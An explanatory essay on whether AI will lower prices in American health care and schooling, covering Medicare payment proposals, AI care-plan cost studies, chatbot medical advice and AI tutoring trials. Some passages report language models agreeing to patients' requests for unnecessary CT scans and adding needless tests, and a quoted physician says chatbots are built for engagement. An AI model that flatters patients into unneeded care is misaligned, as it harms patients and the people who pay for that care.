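Chris Altchek and Adam Boehler, who both profit from AI care, have asked Medicare to pay companies like theirs less each year (Altchek, 2026, *We run AI care companies. Medicare should cut our prices*). Altchek runs Cadence, which manages chronic diseases remotely and announced in June that it had raised $100 million to automate more of that work. Boehler manages Rubicon Founders, a health care investment firm, and used to direct the part of CMS that runs experiments like ACCESS.

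Starting with heart failure care, Medicare would publish five years of falling prices in advance and tie 20 percent of payment to outcomes such as fewer hospital stays. A company that cut its costs faster than the schedule would keep the difference. For example, the price might start at $100 a month and fall by 10 percent a year, while a company's cost starts at $80.

| Year | Price | Surplus if cost falls 30% a year | Surplus if cost falls 5% a year |
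| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100 | $20 | $20 |
| 3 | $81 | $42 | $9 |
| 5 | $66 | $46 | Under $1 |

The payer saves about a third by the fifth year whether the company's cost falls quickly or slowly. If cost falls by 30 percent a year, pass-through is 57 percent and the company's surplus more than doubles. If cost falls by only 5 percent a year, the company barely breaks even and may soon leave the program or neglect its patients. So the outcome depends mostly on how steep the schedule is, and companies know much more about their future costs than Medicare does.

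In 1984, Britain required the newly privatized British Telecom to keep its average price increases at least 3 percentage points a year below inflation. The company cut costs faster than that, and by 1993 regulators had raised the requirement to 7.5 points. Medicare could likewise start with a modest schedule and make the next one steeper.

The proposal would benefit Altchek and Boehler. Five years of guaranteed prices would make their companies easier to finance, and 80 percent of the payment would not depend on results, compared with half in ACCESS. They also want a clinician to remain accountable for the care. That requirement suits companies that already employ clinicians, but it would keep some of the cost of supervision. Still, their basic idea is sound and close to PHTI's recommendation. It would give payers a share of the saving without requiring them to find out each company's costs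 or renegotiate every year.

### Where patients pay cash

Another way to get around payment rules is to let patients pay directly. Laser eye surgery is the usual example, since American insurers rarely cover it. It cost about $2,000 per eye in the late 1990s and costs only a little more today, while prices in general have nearly doubled, so its relative price has fallen by roughly 40 percent. The lasers have also improved. Clinics advertise their prices, patients can compare them, and surgeons who buy better machines cannot bill insurers for them.

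This shows that highly trained labor does not always make a medical service relatively more expensive. But laser eye surgery is unusually easy to shop for. It is quick, patients plan it weeks ahead, and they can keep wearing glasses if they dislike the price. Someone with chest pain can't compare prices. The surgery is also still far from free, even though a computer-controlled laser reshapes the eye in less than a minute. Patients still pay for the surgeon, the examination, the machine and the advertising.

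Paying out of pocket does not always restrain prices either. Most American pet owners have no pet insurance, yet veterinary prices have risen much faster than inflation. Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein and Atul Gupta found in 2017 that spending on pets' health had grown about as fast as spending on people's since the 1990s. Like human medicine, veterinary care depends on skilled labor and new treatments, and worried owners rarely bargain.

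Low-price telehealth is closer to what AI companies want to sell. Amazon's One Medical has offered consultations by message for $29 and by video for $49, and Doctronic charges $39 for a visit and $4 for a prescription renewal. These companies can lower their prices the same day their costs fall, without asking an insurer to change a fee or a billing code. Their prices suggest that competition can bring the price of simple advice close to the cost of providing it. However, they mostly treat common problems that need no physical examination, and they send harder cases to clinics and hospitals that charge ordinary prices.

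Companies such as Hims & Hers charge little or nothing for a consultation and earn their money on the drugs they prescribe, so the price of the whole treatment matters more than the price of the consultation. For an insured patient, a $39 visit may also cost more than a $20 copayment, even when the insurer's total bill is $150.

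## Whether cheaper care means more care

In the late 1980s, American surgeons began removing gallbladders through a few small cuts instead of one long one. Patients went home sooner, which made the operation cheaper. Antonio Legorreta and colleagues traced the effects in one large health plan from 1988 to 1992. The cost per operation fell by about 25 percent, but the rate of operations rose by 59 percent, and the plan's total spending on gallbladder disease went up by 11 percent. Many of the extra patients had probably put up with occasional pain rather than face the old operation.

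AI could have a similar effect wherever it makes care cheaper, quicker or easier to get. The price of a service would then fall, as optimists predict, but spending on it would rise.

### How spending responds to price

The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1 percent. It is normally negative, because people buy less when the price rises. If the elasticity *ε* is the same at every price, a price change multiplies the quantity by (new price ÷ old price)^ε and spending by (new price ÷ old price)^(1+ε). In the table, a clinic that provides 1,000 visits a year at $100 each halves its price.

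| Elasticity | Visits after the price halves | Spending | Change in spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | $50,000 | −50% |
| −0.2 | 1,149 | $57,400 | −43% |
| −1 | 2,000 | $100,000 | none |
| −1.5 | 2,828 | $141,400 | +41% |

If the price of a visit halves and the elasticity is −0.2, visits rise by 15 percent and buyers keep most of the saving. At −1.5, visits nearly triple and total spending rises.

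Insured patients respond to their own share of the bill, so a lower price gives them no new reason to see a doctor if the copayment stays the same. The number of visits can still rise, because clinics try to fill spare appointments and doctors choose most tests. In the gallbladder example, insurance covered most of the bill both before and after, but patients had less pain and took less time off work.

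### What the RAND experiment measured

The usual estimate for medicine, about −0.2, comes from an experiment that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran between 1974 and 1982. RAND randomly assigned about 5,800 non-elderly people in six parts of the country to insurance plans that charged them nothing, 25 percent, 50 percent or 95 percent of their medical bills. No family paid more than a yearly cap, which depended on income and never exceeded $1,000. People with free care used about 45 percent more care than people on the 95 percent plan.

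Random assignment makes this some of the best evidence in health economics, but the single elasticity estimate simplifies it. Once a family reached its cap, further care that year was free, so the price changed during the year. Aviva Aron-Dine, Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein showed in 2013 that the estimated elasticity depends heavily on how researchers account for that change.

A better reason to doubt that RAND's elasticity of −0.2 applies to AI is that the experiment changed only the money price of care, while a chatbot also saves patients time. Participants with free care still had to book an appointment, travel and sit in a waiting room. In 2015, Kristin Ray and colleagues estimated that an average American medical visit takes the patient about two hours, and that this time is worth $43, more than the average patient pays out of pocket.

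The RAND experiment covered too few people in each place to change how local hospitals and doctors worked. When Medicare insured nearly all older Americans in the 1960s, hospitals expanded and bought new equipment. Finkelstein estimated in 2007 that hospital spending rose more than six times as much as RAND-style estimates would have predicted. AI that makes diagnosis cheap for a whole country would be closer to Medicare than to the experiment.

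Finally, RAND measured demand for familiar kinds of care, but people ask chatbots many questions they would never have taken to a doctor. The formula can't estimate how many they will ask when asking is free, because at a price of zero any negative elasticity implies infinite demand. Actual demand is limited because people run out of questions or lose interest in the answers, but an experiment from the 1970s can't show where that limit is.

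### What AI recommends

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that an AI adviser in Kenyan clinics cost about half a US cent per consultation to run. Tests and referrals cost far more, so if the adviser recommends even slightly more of them, the added cost can exceed what was saved on the advice.

In a 2026 study in *NEJM AI*, Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the presenting information from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits, asked each system for a plan, and compared it with the treating physician's plan. At 2026 Medicare rates, the AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit and the physicians' plans cost $97, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026).

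TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) describes the method in more detail. The averages are for 20 general-purpose language models, and the notes came from MTSamples, a public collection. The researchers used other language models to extract the orders from both sets of plans and price them. The models' averages ranged from $209 to $599 per visit.

Nearly half the gap came from tests, which cost $176 per visit in the AI plans and $71 in the physicians'. Most of the rest came from referrals to specialists. Physicians had ordered no tests in about two-thirds of the visits, and the AI systems added some in 45 to 79 percent of those. These were often routine blood tests, such as a blood count, a cholesterol panel and a thyroid test. The systems built for medicine did not order less. Telling the systems to watch costs narrowed the gap but did not close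 it.

Medicare pays about $130 for a fairly complex office visit, and the physician's orders add $97, for a total of $227. If a free AI replaced the physician and nobody cut back its orders, the total would be $314, or 38 percent more. The model with the least expensive orders, at $209, would cost slightly less than the physician. Americans make roughly a billion visits to doctors' offices a year, so an extra $217 in orders per visit would add about 4 percent to national health spending.

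That last figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast, since doctors don't follow AI advice blindly and the study did not test what they do with it. The doctors in the comparison had also examined the patients, so they could rule out problems that the AI, working from notes, could not. A doctor can order one test and wait for the result, whereas the AI had to write its whole plan at once. The prices cover only the first round of care, so they leave out the follow-up that extra tests lead to and any savings from finding a disease early. And because the notes are public, some models may have been trained on them and the doctors' plans, which would have made the AI plans more like the doctors' and the gap look smaller than it is.

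The physicians were not always right either. According to TechTarget, nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included tests or other orders that the physician had omitted. But an AI plan can also omit needed care, even if it includes unnecessary orders. In a test of 100 clinical cases described in PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, the models scored between 28 and 67 percent for completeness, a measure of whether they recommended every action that specialists considered highly appropriate.

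Another study from the same autumn seems to suggest the opposite. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Clalit Health Services in Israel tested six AI models on recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments that doctors should usually avoid. They turned 15 recommendations into 225 scenarios, including some in which the patient needed nothing and parallel versions with details that justified the test (Blizovsky, 2026, on the Israeli science site Hayadan). Swan (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* that the models advised against unneeded care in 94.6 percent of cases and against needed care in only 0.6 percent.

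The two results are compatible because the Israeli scenarios concern warnings well known in the medical literature, and no medical society has published a warning against every blood test that a model might add to an ordinary visit. The models in the Israeli study also recommended many unnecessary tests in situations where doctors themselves disagree. They recommended needless thyroid ultrasounds in 42.8 percent of responses about small nodules found by chance, and needless electrocardiograms in 28.3 percent of those about low-risk patients. On identical cases, the rate of unnecessary recommendations could be below 10 percent for one chatbot and 80 percent for another.

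Models trained mostly on what doctors write may also share doctors' caution. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* compared two small models with a hospital's panel of cancer specialists. One model proposed expensive PET-CT scans for several patients and never recommended palliative care, which is sometimes the best option.

Patients who push for a scan may get one more easily from software. In the simulated emergency visits of *SycoEval-EM (2026)*, language models agreed to 44 percent of requests for unnecessary CT scans, compared with 27 percent of requests for opioids. The paper suggests that the models give more weight to immediate dangers, such as an overdose, than to the delayed and uncertain harms of a scan. The Israeli researchers have not yet tested whether their models remain restrained when a patient insists.

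Developers can design AI to be more restrained about ordering tests. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which tracks what tests cost, reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases while spending 19 percent less per case, according to Medical Economics. It had a budget of $8,000 per case, and the physicians worked without colleagues or reference books. But someone still has to decide how much a small chance of catching a disease is worth, and that choice is political as well as technical. *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who warns that AI designed to do everything possible for each patient would put the country on a path to bankruptcy, while AI designed to save money would bring accusations of "AI death panels" within a week.

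### Free advice from chatbots

General-purpose chatbots already give medical advice on a large scale. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health care, and that about seven in ten of these conversations happened outside normal clinic hours. In a 2024 survey by KFF, a health research organization, about one in six American adults said they used a chatbot for health information at least once a month.

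These figures are a poor measure of how much medical care the chatbots provide, because they count both questions about drug side effects and requests to explain an insurance bill. The problem is worst in mental health. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) points out that surveys put crisis help, companionship and looking up a therapist's phone number in the same category.

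The most important unknown for spending is whether this advice replaces visits or prompts them, and nobody has good data on it yet. The nearest evidence comes from video and telephone consultations. In 2017, Scott Ashwood and colleagues studied Californians whose insurance covered calls to a telehealth company for coughs, sore throats and similar complaints. They estimated that 12 percent of the calls replaced a visit to another provider, while 88 percent were care that people would not otherwise have sought. A call cost about $79 and an office visit $146, but because so few calls replaced visits, spending on these illnesses rose by $45 a year per user.

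A free chatbot differs because the insurer pays nothing for the conversation. Its effect on the insurer's spending depends on how many visits it prevents, how many it prompts and which tests patients ask for. Suppose a visit costs $150 and leads to $97 of tests and referrals, the physicians' average in the study by Aran and colleagues. Each avoided visit then saves $247. If the chatbot instead sends someone to a doctor who orders all $314 of the tests and referrals it suggested, that visit costs $464, which cancels the savings from almost two avoided visits.

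Dr. Shelly, a neurologist at an Israeli hospital, says patients sometimes arrive asking for extensive testing because several AI platforms recommended it, according to AFORAM, a charity that supports the hospital. One doctor's impression is weak evidence, because doctors don't see the patients who stayed home after a chatbot reassured them.

A chatbot can reduce visits only if people understand and trust its advice. In an Oxford-led trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 British adults ten medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 35 percent of the time, and chose the right kind of care no more often than people who used a search engine or another method of their choice. The chatbot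 users often left out important symptoms or overlooked the right suggestion among several. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

Models also answer laypeople differently than they answer clinicians. Flathers and colleagues gave 41 models the same 19 mental health cases, wording each as a clinician, a family member and the person affected might. Many models gave the clinician something like a specialist's consultation and gave the others hedged, simplified advice. This may be sensible, because a layperson can't safely act on a list of drugs. But free answers become less able to replace professionals the more often they tell people to see one. Wachter adds that companies design chatbots to keep people using them, which is a different goal from making them well.

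Even if free advice replaces many visits, official statistics will hardly show it. The American consumer price index tracks the prices of specific services from month to month, such as a standard office visit at a particular practice. Suppose 100 people pay $100 each for a visit, and a year later 30 of them ask a free chatbot instead. The other 70 still pay $100, so the index shows no change, although the average cost of getting an answer has fallen from $100 to $70. In the spending data, people appear to have bought less medical care. If the 30 had easy problems, the remaining visits will be longer and harder on average, and the average bill per visit may go up.

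William Nordhaus found a similar gap in the history of lighting. In 1996, he calculated that the price of a given amount of light had fallen far more since 1800 than conventional price indexes suggested. Those indexes tracked the prices of candles, oil and electricity, but missed most of the gain when people switched from one to the next. A free chatbot is an extreme case because it has no price to track, and a paid subscription is counted as spending on software, not health. Statistics could therefore show medicine becoming more expensive for years while many people got more medical help for less money.

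### Forecasts of total spending

*The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* (Sahni, Stein and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of savings. It estimates that wider use of AI could cut American health spending by 5 to 10 percent within five years, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars, without reducing quality or access. The estimate covers only technology that existed at the time and explicitly excludes generative AI, so it does not directly measure savings from chatbots, scribes or diagnostic agents.

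Sahni and colleagues listed uses of AI in hospitals, physician groups and private insurers, estimated what each could save, and scaled the results up to the country. Most of the savings for hospitals and physicians come from running clinics and operating rooms better, and most of those for insurers come from handling claims and managing patients' care. Three of the four authors worked for McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises hospitals and insurers on adopting technology and so benefits if they expect large savings. The fourth was the Harvard economist David Cutler. The authors acknowledge that many of their conclusions rest on experience with client organizations rather than on controlled trials, and that the evidence is less rigorous than economists usually expect.

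In one of their examples, a regional hospital that was losing surgeries to its competitors used AI to rearrange its operating room schedule, and open time increased by 30 percent. A hospital that wants more surgeries will fill that time with more patients, and spending will rise unless those patients would otherwise have had surgery elsewhere.

A small increase in the amount of care can cancel the saving from lower prices. If AI cuts unit cost by 10 percent and 40 percent of that reaches payers, prices fall by 4 percent. A 4.2 percent increase in the amount of care then returns spending to its original level. Even the full 5 to 10 percent saving would offset only about 9 to 18 months of spending growth at the 2024 rate.

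Sahni and Cutler returned to the subject in August 2026 with three new coauthors, in *The Value Opportunity from Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Health Care Spending*, published in *NEJM Catalyst Innovations in Care Delivery*. The same journal has also published the opposite forecast. In *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, Kocher, Zhao and Duffy argue that AI is more likely to raise spending than to lower it in the short to medium term, while substantially improving access and quality. They consider new drugs, remote monitoring, chronic care, services sold directly to consumers, advice for clinicians and administrative work. Their main reasons are fee-for-service payment and the lack of competition among hospitals and insurers.

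Their article, which they call a thought exercise, does not test the prediction experimentally. Bob Kocher is a partner at Venrock, a venture capital firm that invests in health companies, though it is hard to see how this forecast would help him. The argument fits the evidence on telehealth, billing and AI-written plans better than a forecast of savings does. But most of that evidence comes from the early years of new tools, before insurers had adjusted their fees.

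The two forecasts could both be right. Sahni and colleagues estimate what AI could save if organizations used it well and the amount of care stayed about the same. Kocher and colleagues predict what organizations will do when most of them earn more by providing more care. Both groups list misaligned incentives among the obstacles, and Kocher and colleagues accept that AI could slow spending if regulators changed how Medicare and other insurers pay.

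Hannah Neprash, an economist at the University of Minnesota, said at a conference covered in AJMC's *Experts Weigh Cost-Saving Promises of AI in Health Care* (2026) that nobody yet knows what AI will do to total health spending. She gave examples of software that could lower spending and software that could raise it. Software that turns a CT scan into a three-dimensional model of the heart's arteries can spare patients an invasive test. Software that searches for thin bones on old scans or polyps during a colonoscopy finds more abnormalities, each of which can lead to further tests and procedures of uncertain benefit.

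Health spending seems more likely to rise than fall over the next several years, because AI is already increasing the supply of care and the bills for it, while payment reform has barely begun. Over a longer period, spending will depend much more on whether AI leads to cheap cures or expensive new treatments.

### When higher spending is a gain

Suppose a woman would pay up to $80 to have someone look at a mole that worries her. The clinic charges $120, so she doesn't go. AI then lowers the clinic's cost of providing a visit to $50 and the price to $60, so she goes. Health spending rises by $60, but she is $20 better off and the clinic gains $10. Now suppose an insured man accepts a scan because it's free to him. He values the reassurance at $30, but the scan costs $250 to provide. Spending rises again, and this time society is $220 worse off.

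Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from spending data alone, so they have to look at health. In the RAND experiment, people who had to pay for care used less of it, and they cut effective and ineffective care by about the same proportion. Free care made little measurable difference to the average participant's health. But poor people with high blood pressure controlled it better when care was free, enough to lower their estimated risk of death. If AI makes care easier to get, people will probably use more of both effective and ineffective care, and most of the benefit will go to those who now go without.

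A natural experiment in Oregon gave similar results. In 2008, the state had more applicants for Medicaid than places, so it held a lottery. Amy Finkelstein, Katherine Baicker and colleagues found that coverage raised use of care by roughly a third, cut the rate of depression by about 30 percent, and nearly eliminated ruinous medical bills. Coverage did not clearly improve blood pressure or cholesterol within two years. Most people would count the relief from depression and debt as a gain, even though spending rose.

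Cheaper care can also mean more care that patients don't need, as happened in South Korea. From around 1999, clinics there offered cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid alongside a national cancer screening program. By 2011, doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate, but deaths from it had not changed. Nearly all the patients had surgery. Most needed thyroid hormone for life, and some suffered damage to their vocal cords. The country would have been healthier with fewer scans. The chatbots in the Israeli study did worst on small thyroid nodules.

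The amount of extra care that AI generates is therefore a poor measure of its worth. More treatment for uncontrolled blood pressure would justify substantial extra spending, because it costs little and prevents strokes, but more routine blood panels for healthy adults would not. Researchers could identify which extra care is worthwhile by tracking patients' health as well as their bills, but hospitals seldom do this when they buy software. Sahni and colleagues proposed judging AI by its "total mission value", which includes quality, access and patients' experience as well as money. According to Medical Economics, a framework of that name still has no validated measures.

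Someone has to pay for care even when it is worthwhile. Michael Chernew, a Harvard health economist, told the same conference as Neprash that a treatment's value doesn't justify ignoring the fiscal problem. If AI finds a million more people who would benefit from a $5,000 treatment, treating them would cost $5 billion a year. That would raise premiums and taxes, including for people who don't receive the treatment.

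## Schools, tutoring and degrees

A private math tutor in an American city might charge $60 an hour. ChatGPT will explain an equation for free, at any hour and as many times as the child asks, so AI can undercut private tutors quickly. Schooling is a much larger expense. American public schools spend about $16,500 per pupil a year, and explanations are only part of what they provide. They also supervise children while their parents work, make them practice when they don't want to, bring them together with other children, and certify what they have learned.

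### What an AI tutor leaves out

The supervision children get at school is worth a lot on its own. A school year of 180 days, at six and a half hours a day, comes to 1,170 hours, so $16,500 per child is about $14 an hour, less than many babysitters charge. An AI tutor that taught perfectly but left a seven-year-old unsupervised would be little use to parents with jobs.

Explanations were cheap long before ChatGPT, but motivation is harder to supply. Khan Academy has offered free math lessons online since 2008. Harvard and MIT later opened hundreds of free courses to anyone, but Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found that only about 3 percent of the people who joined one in 2017–18 finished it. In 2015, Stanford's CREDO center studied full-time online charter schools, which are publicly funded and teach children at home. For every year they attended, their pupils fell behind similar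 pupils at ordinary schools by the equivalent of a full school year in math. Some had probably left ordinary schools because of illness or bullying, which the comparison could not fully account for.

Universities supervise students less than schools do, and certification is a larger part of what they provide. American workers gain far more pay from completing the last year of a bachelor's degree than from completing any earlier year, though the last year's courses are unlikely to be that much more useful. Economists disagree about how much of a degree's value comes from skills and how much from proving to employers that the graduate is able and persistent. A student who learned the same material from a chatbot would still need to prove this to employers. Students also pay for the company of their classmates, who may become friends, spouses or business partners.

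### Where the money goes

Helland and Tabarrok calculate that about 53 percent of American school spending has gone to instructional staff since 1950, with little change from decade to decade. In federal statistics, all pay and benefits make up roughly 80 percent of running costs, so about another quarter goes to counselors, bus drivers, cooks, office workers and other staff. The rest covers supplies, energy and outside contractors. Construction adds roughly a tenth on top of running costs.

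Suppose a school spends 53 percent of its budget on teachers, and an aide costs half as much as a teacher. The table shows how an AI tutor priced at $15 per pupil would change the school's costs.

| How the school uses the AI tutor | Change in cost per pupil |
| --- | --- |
| Keeps all its teachers | +0.1% |
| Aides replace teachers for a third of lessons | −9% |
| The same, in groups twice as large | −13% |
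| Aides replace all teachers, in ordinary groups | −26% |

AI saves a school money only if the school employs fewer adults or pays them less. The price of the software hardly matters. A school that cut all its teachers would still spend about three-quarters as much as before.

Instruction accounts for a little over a quarter of spending at American public universities, many of which also run hospitals, laboratories and dormitories. Research accounted for about 10 percent of spending between 1980 and 2014, according to Helland and Tabarrok, while the share for running buildings fell from 9 to 7 percent. Free software that replaced every lecturer would cut total spending by about a quarter. Tuition could fall by a larger percentage, since hospital revenue and research grants cover some of the other spending.

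### What the experiments found

There is little good evidence on whether AI tutors work. Stanford SCALE's review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) drew on a collection of 1,686 papers and found 52 that could test cause and effect. Only five of the 42 studies of tools for students took place in American schools. Students generally learned more when they used AI for explanations and practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

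Researchers usually measure gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.3 moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. In 1984, the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that one-to-one tutoring raised scores by two standard deviations, a figure that promoters of AI tutors still quote. In later trials, tutoring programs raised scores by an average of about 0.3 standard deviations, according to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026).

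| What pupils received | Gain (standard deviations) | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria: AI tutoring after school, six weeks | 0.23 | $48 per pupil |
| Tennessee: Khan Academy with an AI tutor, one year | 0.06–0.08 | $15 per pupil |
| United States: AI advice for human tutors, one year (rough estimate) | 0.02 | $20 per tutor |
| Intensive human tutoring, one year | 0.2–0.4 | Several thousand dollars per pupil |

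The Nigerian result comes from a World Bank trial at nine public secondary schools in Benin City. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025) chose participants at random from first-year pupils who had volunteered. In June and July 2024, those pupils could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions, working in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. A teacher supplied an opening prompt and walked around the room to keep pairs on task. Participants also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's regular English exam, although it covered the whole year's material.

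The pupils who were not chosen got no extra lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of up to 18 more hours of supervised English. De Simone and colleagues think the teachers' presence explains little, because tutoring in large groups usually has small effects. A third of the pupils attended one school, and excluding that school lowers the effect on the full test, which also covered computer skills, from 0.31 to 0.16. De Simone and colleagues equate the gain in English with a year and a half of ordinary Nigerian schooling, but the comparison partly reflects how little pupils there learn in an ordinary year. The $48 includes the cost of developing the lessons, and each additional pupil costs only about $9.

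A Google trial in Sierra Leone largely avoids the problem of extra time because math teachers used the company's Gemini chatbot in half their regular lessons. Pupils again worked in pairs. Walker and colleagues report that scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations among 1,423 pupils over the eight weeks, and that pupils who were already ahead gained more. In both African trials, a teacher ran the session and made sure pupils used the software.

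The longest American trial had much smaller effects. Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, over two school years. Pupils who were behind in math used them in daily remedial sessions that they already had to attend. Their gains were about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy's exercises without the AI, apparently because most pupils made little use of the tutor. Nearly all of them tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17 percent of sessions that included a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and many of the others were bare answers.

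Better design may help. Khan Academy has since made Khanmigo open automatically during practice. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a tutor called Goblins that speaks through a cartoon of the pupil's own teacher. In an Arizona district, half of 6,000 middle schoolers used it to solve at least two problems a week, far more than usual for educational software. Those pupils also scored higher in math, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

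The Tennessee program costs $15 for a gain of about 0.07 standard deviations, or about $21 per tenth of a standard deviation. Human tutoring that costs $3,000 for a gain of 0.3 standard deviations comes to $1,000 per tenth. The software is much cheaper for the gain it produces, but it cannot replace a tutor, because buying four subscriptions per pupil would not quadruple the gain.

Other developers give the AI to the tutor. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested a program that suggests replies to tutors who teach children by text chat. They randomly gave it to about half of 783 tutors. Pupils whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a session's topic, and 9 points more likely if their tutor had been among the lowest rated. The tutoring company still pays every tutor, so the program adds to its costs. It would save money only if the company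 could get the same results from less experienced tutors at lower pay.

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) had an AI write tutoring messages, and expert tutors checked each one before a pupil saw it. The 165 British pupils did at least as well as with human tutors alone. Labor costs barely change if each expert checks one conversation at a time, but they could fall sharply if each could safely supervise ten. How far schools can reduce supervision is uncertain, because the human tutor's involvement seems to be a key factor in whether AI-assisted tutoring works (Langreo, 2026, *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*).

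### When AI reduced learning

The University of Maryland asked the education researcher Jing Liu to test an AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 of its students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses in the fall of 2025. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026) reports that, among sections of the same course, students with the assistant earned final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. They also took part much less in the course's online activities. The estimated losses were larger for students whose parents had not been to college. The exact size of the effects is uncertain because the study included only 30 instructors, but the fall in participation was just as large across the full sample.

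Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect in math classes at a Turkish high school. Pupils who practiced with an ordinary version of GPT-4 solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than pupils without it, but scored 17 percent lower than those pupils on a later exam taken without help. A version that gave hints written by teachers and withheld answers largely prevented the drop in exam scores.

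Students can also learn more with an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterward and 0.21 higher a week later. The gains seemed to disappear among those who had the AI write the essay for them, though fewer than ten students did only that.

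The fixed time limit may explain much of the difference from Maryland. In the experiment, nearly everyone studied for the full 35 minutes, so AI could make that time more useful but not shorten it. When Brazilian business students prepared a presentation at their own pace, those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for those without it, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Because students learn by doing the work, saving time on it does not necessarily raise productivity the way it does in an office.

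Teachers can save time with less risk, but so far they have not saved much. In a trial in England, ChatGPT cut lesson planning by 25 minutes a week, which is less than 1 percent of a 50-hour working week. Walker and colleagues also describe a Turkish trial in which pupils became less motivated when their teachers had a chatbot, which the teachers used mainly to make class materials. AI looks more promising for marking. In a Brazilian program covering about 19,000 pupils, automated feedback improved their essays, and adding human graders did not improve them further.

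Almost all these trials added AI to a school or course that kept its usual staff. They show how AI can improve or damage teaching at low cost, but not whether a school could teach as well with fewer teachers.

### What AI-based schools charge

At Alpha School, a chain of private schools that began in Austin, Texas, children spend about two hours a day on academic lessons on a computer and the rest of the day on projects and practical skills. The adults, called guides, coach and motivate the children instead of giving lessons. In 2025, Alpha charged about $40,000 a year in Austin and $75,000 in San Francisco. An average American private school charges roughly $13,000.

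The money goes largely to staff. Alpha has advertised guide jobs at $100,000 or more, and a parent who reviewed the Austin school in 2025 put the ratio at about five children per adult. At those figures, guides' pay comes to $20,000 per child. Public schools pay teachers about $72,000 and have one for every 15 pupils, which comes to $4,800 per pupil. Even with ten children per guide, Alpha would spend twice as much per child on guides as a public school spends on teachers.

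Alpha says, based on its own analysis of standardized tests, that its pupils learn at least twice as fast as others. No outside researcher has tested this by comparing children who won and lost a lottery for places, and families who can pay $40,000 differ from others in many ways. Even if the claim is true, Alpha's success may depend on its guides. Its high price doesn't prove that AI schooling has to be expensive, because Alpha sells to rich families and has no reason to charge less than they will pay. It has charged about $10,000 in Brownsville, a much poorer city on the Mexican border.

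### Online degrees

Online degrees have already given universities a chance to teach many more people at low cost. In 2014, Georgia Tech began offering its master's degree in computer science online for about $7,000 in total, compared with about $45,000 on campus for students from other states. The university reuses recorded lectures for years, teaches hundreds of students in a course, and pays part-time assistants to grade their work. Since 2016 it has also used an AI teaching assistant, Jill Watson, to answer routine questions. More than 10,000 students are now enrolled.

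Joshua Goodman, Julia Melkers and Amanda Pallais studied who benefited from the degree. In the program's first years, Georgia Tech mainly admitted applicants above a certain college grade average, so the researchers compared applicants just above that cutoff with those just below it. Applicants just above it were much more likely to enroll in any degree program, because few of those who missed out enrolled elsewhere. Most students were employed adults in their thirties. The cheap degree attracted new students instead of taking them from expensive programs, and Georgia Tech did not have to cut its campus price.

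A few universities followed. The University of Texas at Austin offers an online computer science master's for about $10,000, and Western Governors University, a nonprofit that teaches only online, charges around $8,000 a year. David Deming and colleagues found in 2015 that colleges with more online students charged less, and that online degrees had become cheaper relative to other degrees since 2006.

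Most universities passed on little or none of the savings from online teaching to students. In a 2017 survey by WCET, an association for online education, more than half the colleges said online students paid more than campus students once fees were included. The University of Southern California charged more than $100,000 for an online master's in social work, a profession with modest pay. Many universities hired outside companies to run such programs and gave them around half the tuition, much of which the companies spent on advertising. When the pandemic forced nearly all teaching online in 2020, a few universities cut tuition by 10 percent, but most kept it the same.

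Cheaper teaching can also be worse. At DeVry, a large for-profit university, Eric Bettinger and colleagues found that taking a course online instead of in person lowered the average student's grade from about a B− to a C. Students who do best online tend to be like Georgia Tech's, who already have a degree and a reason to finish.

### Rules for schools and colleges

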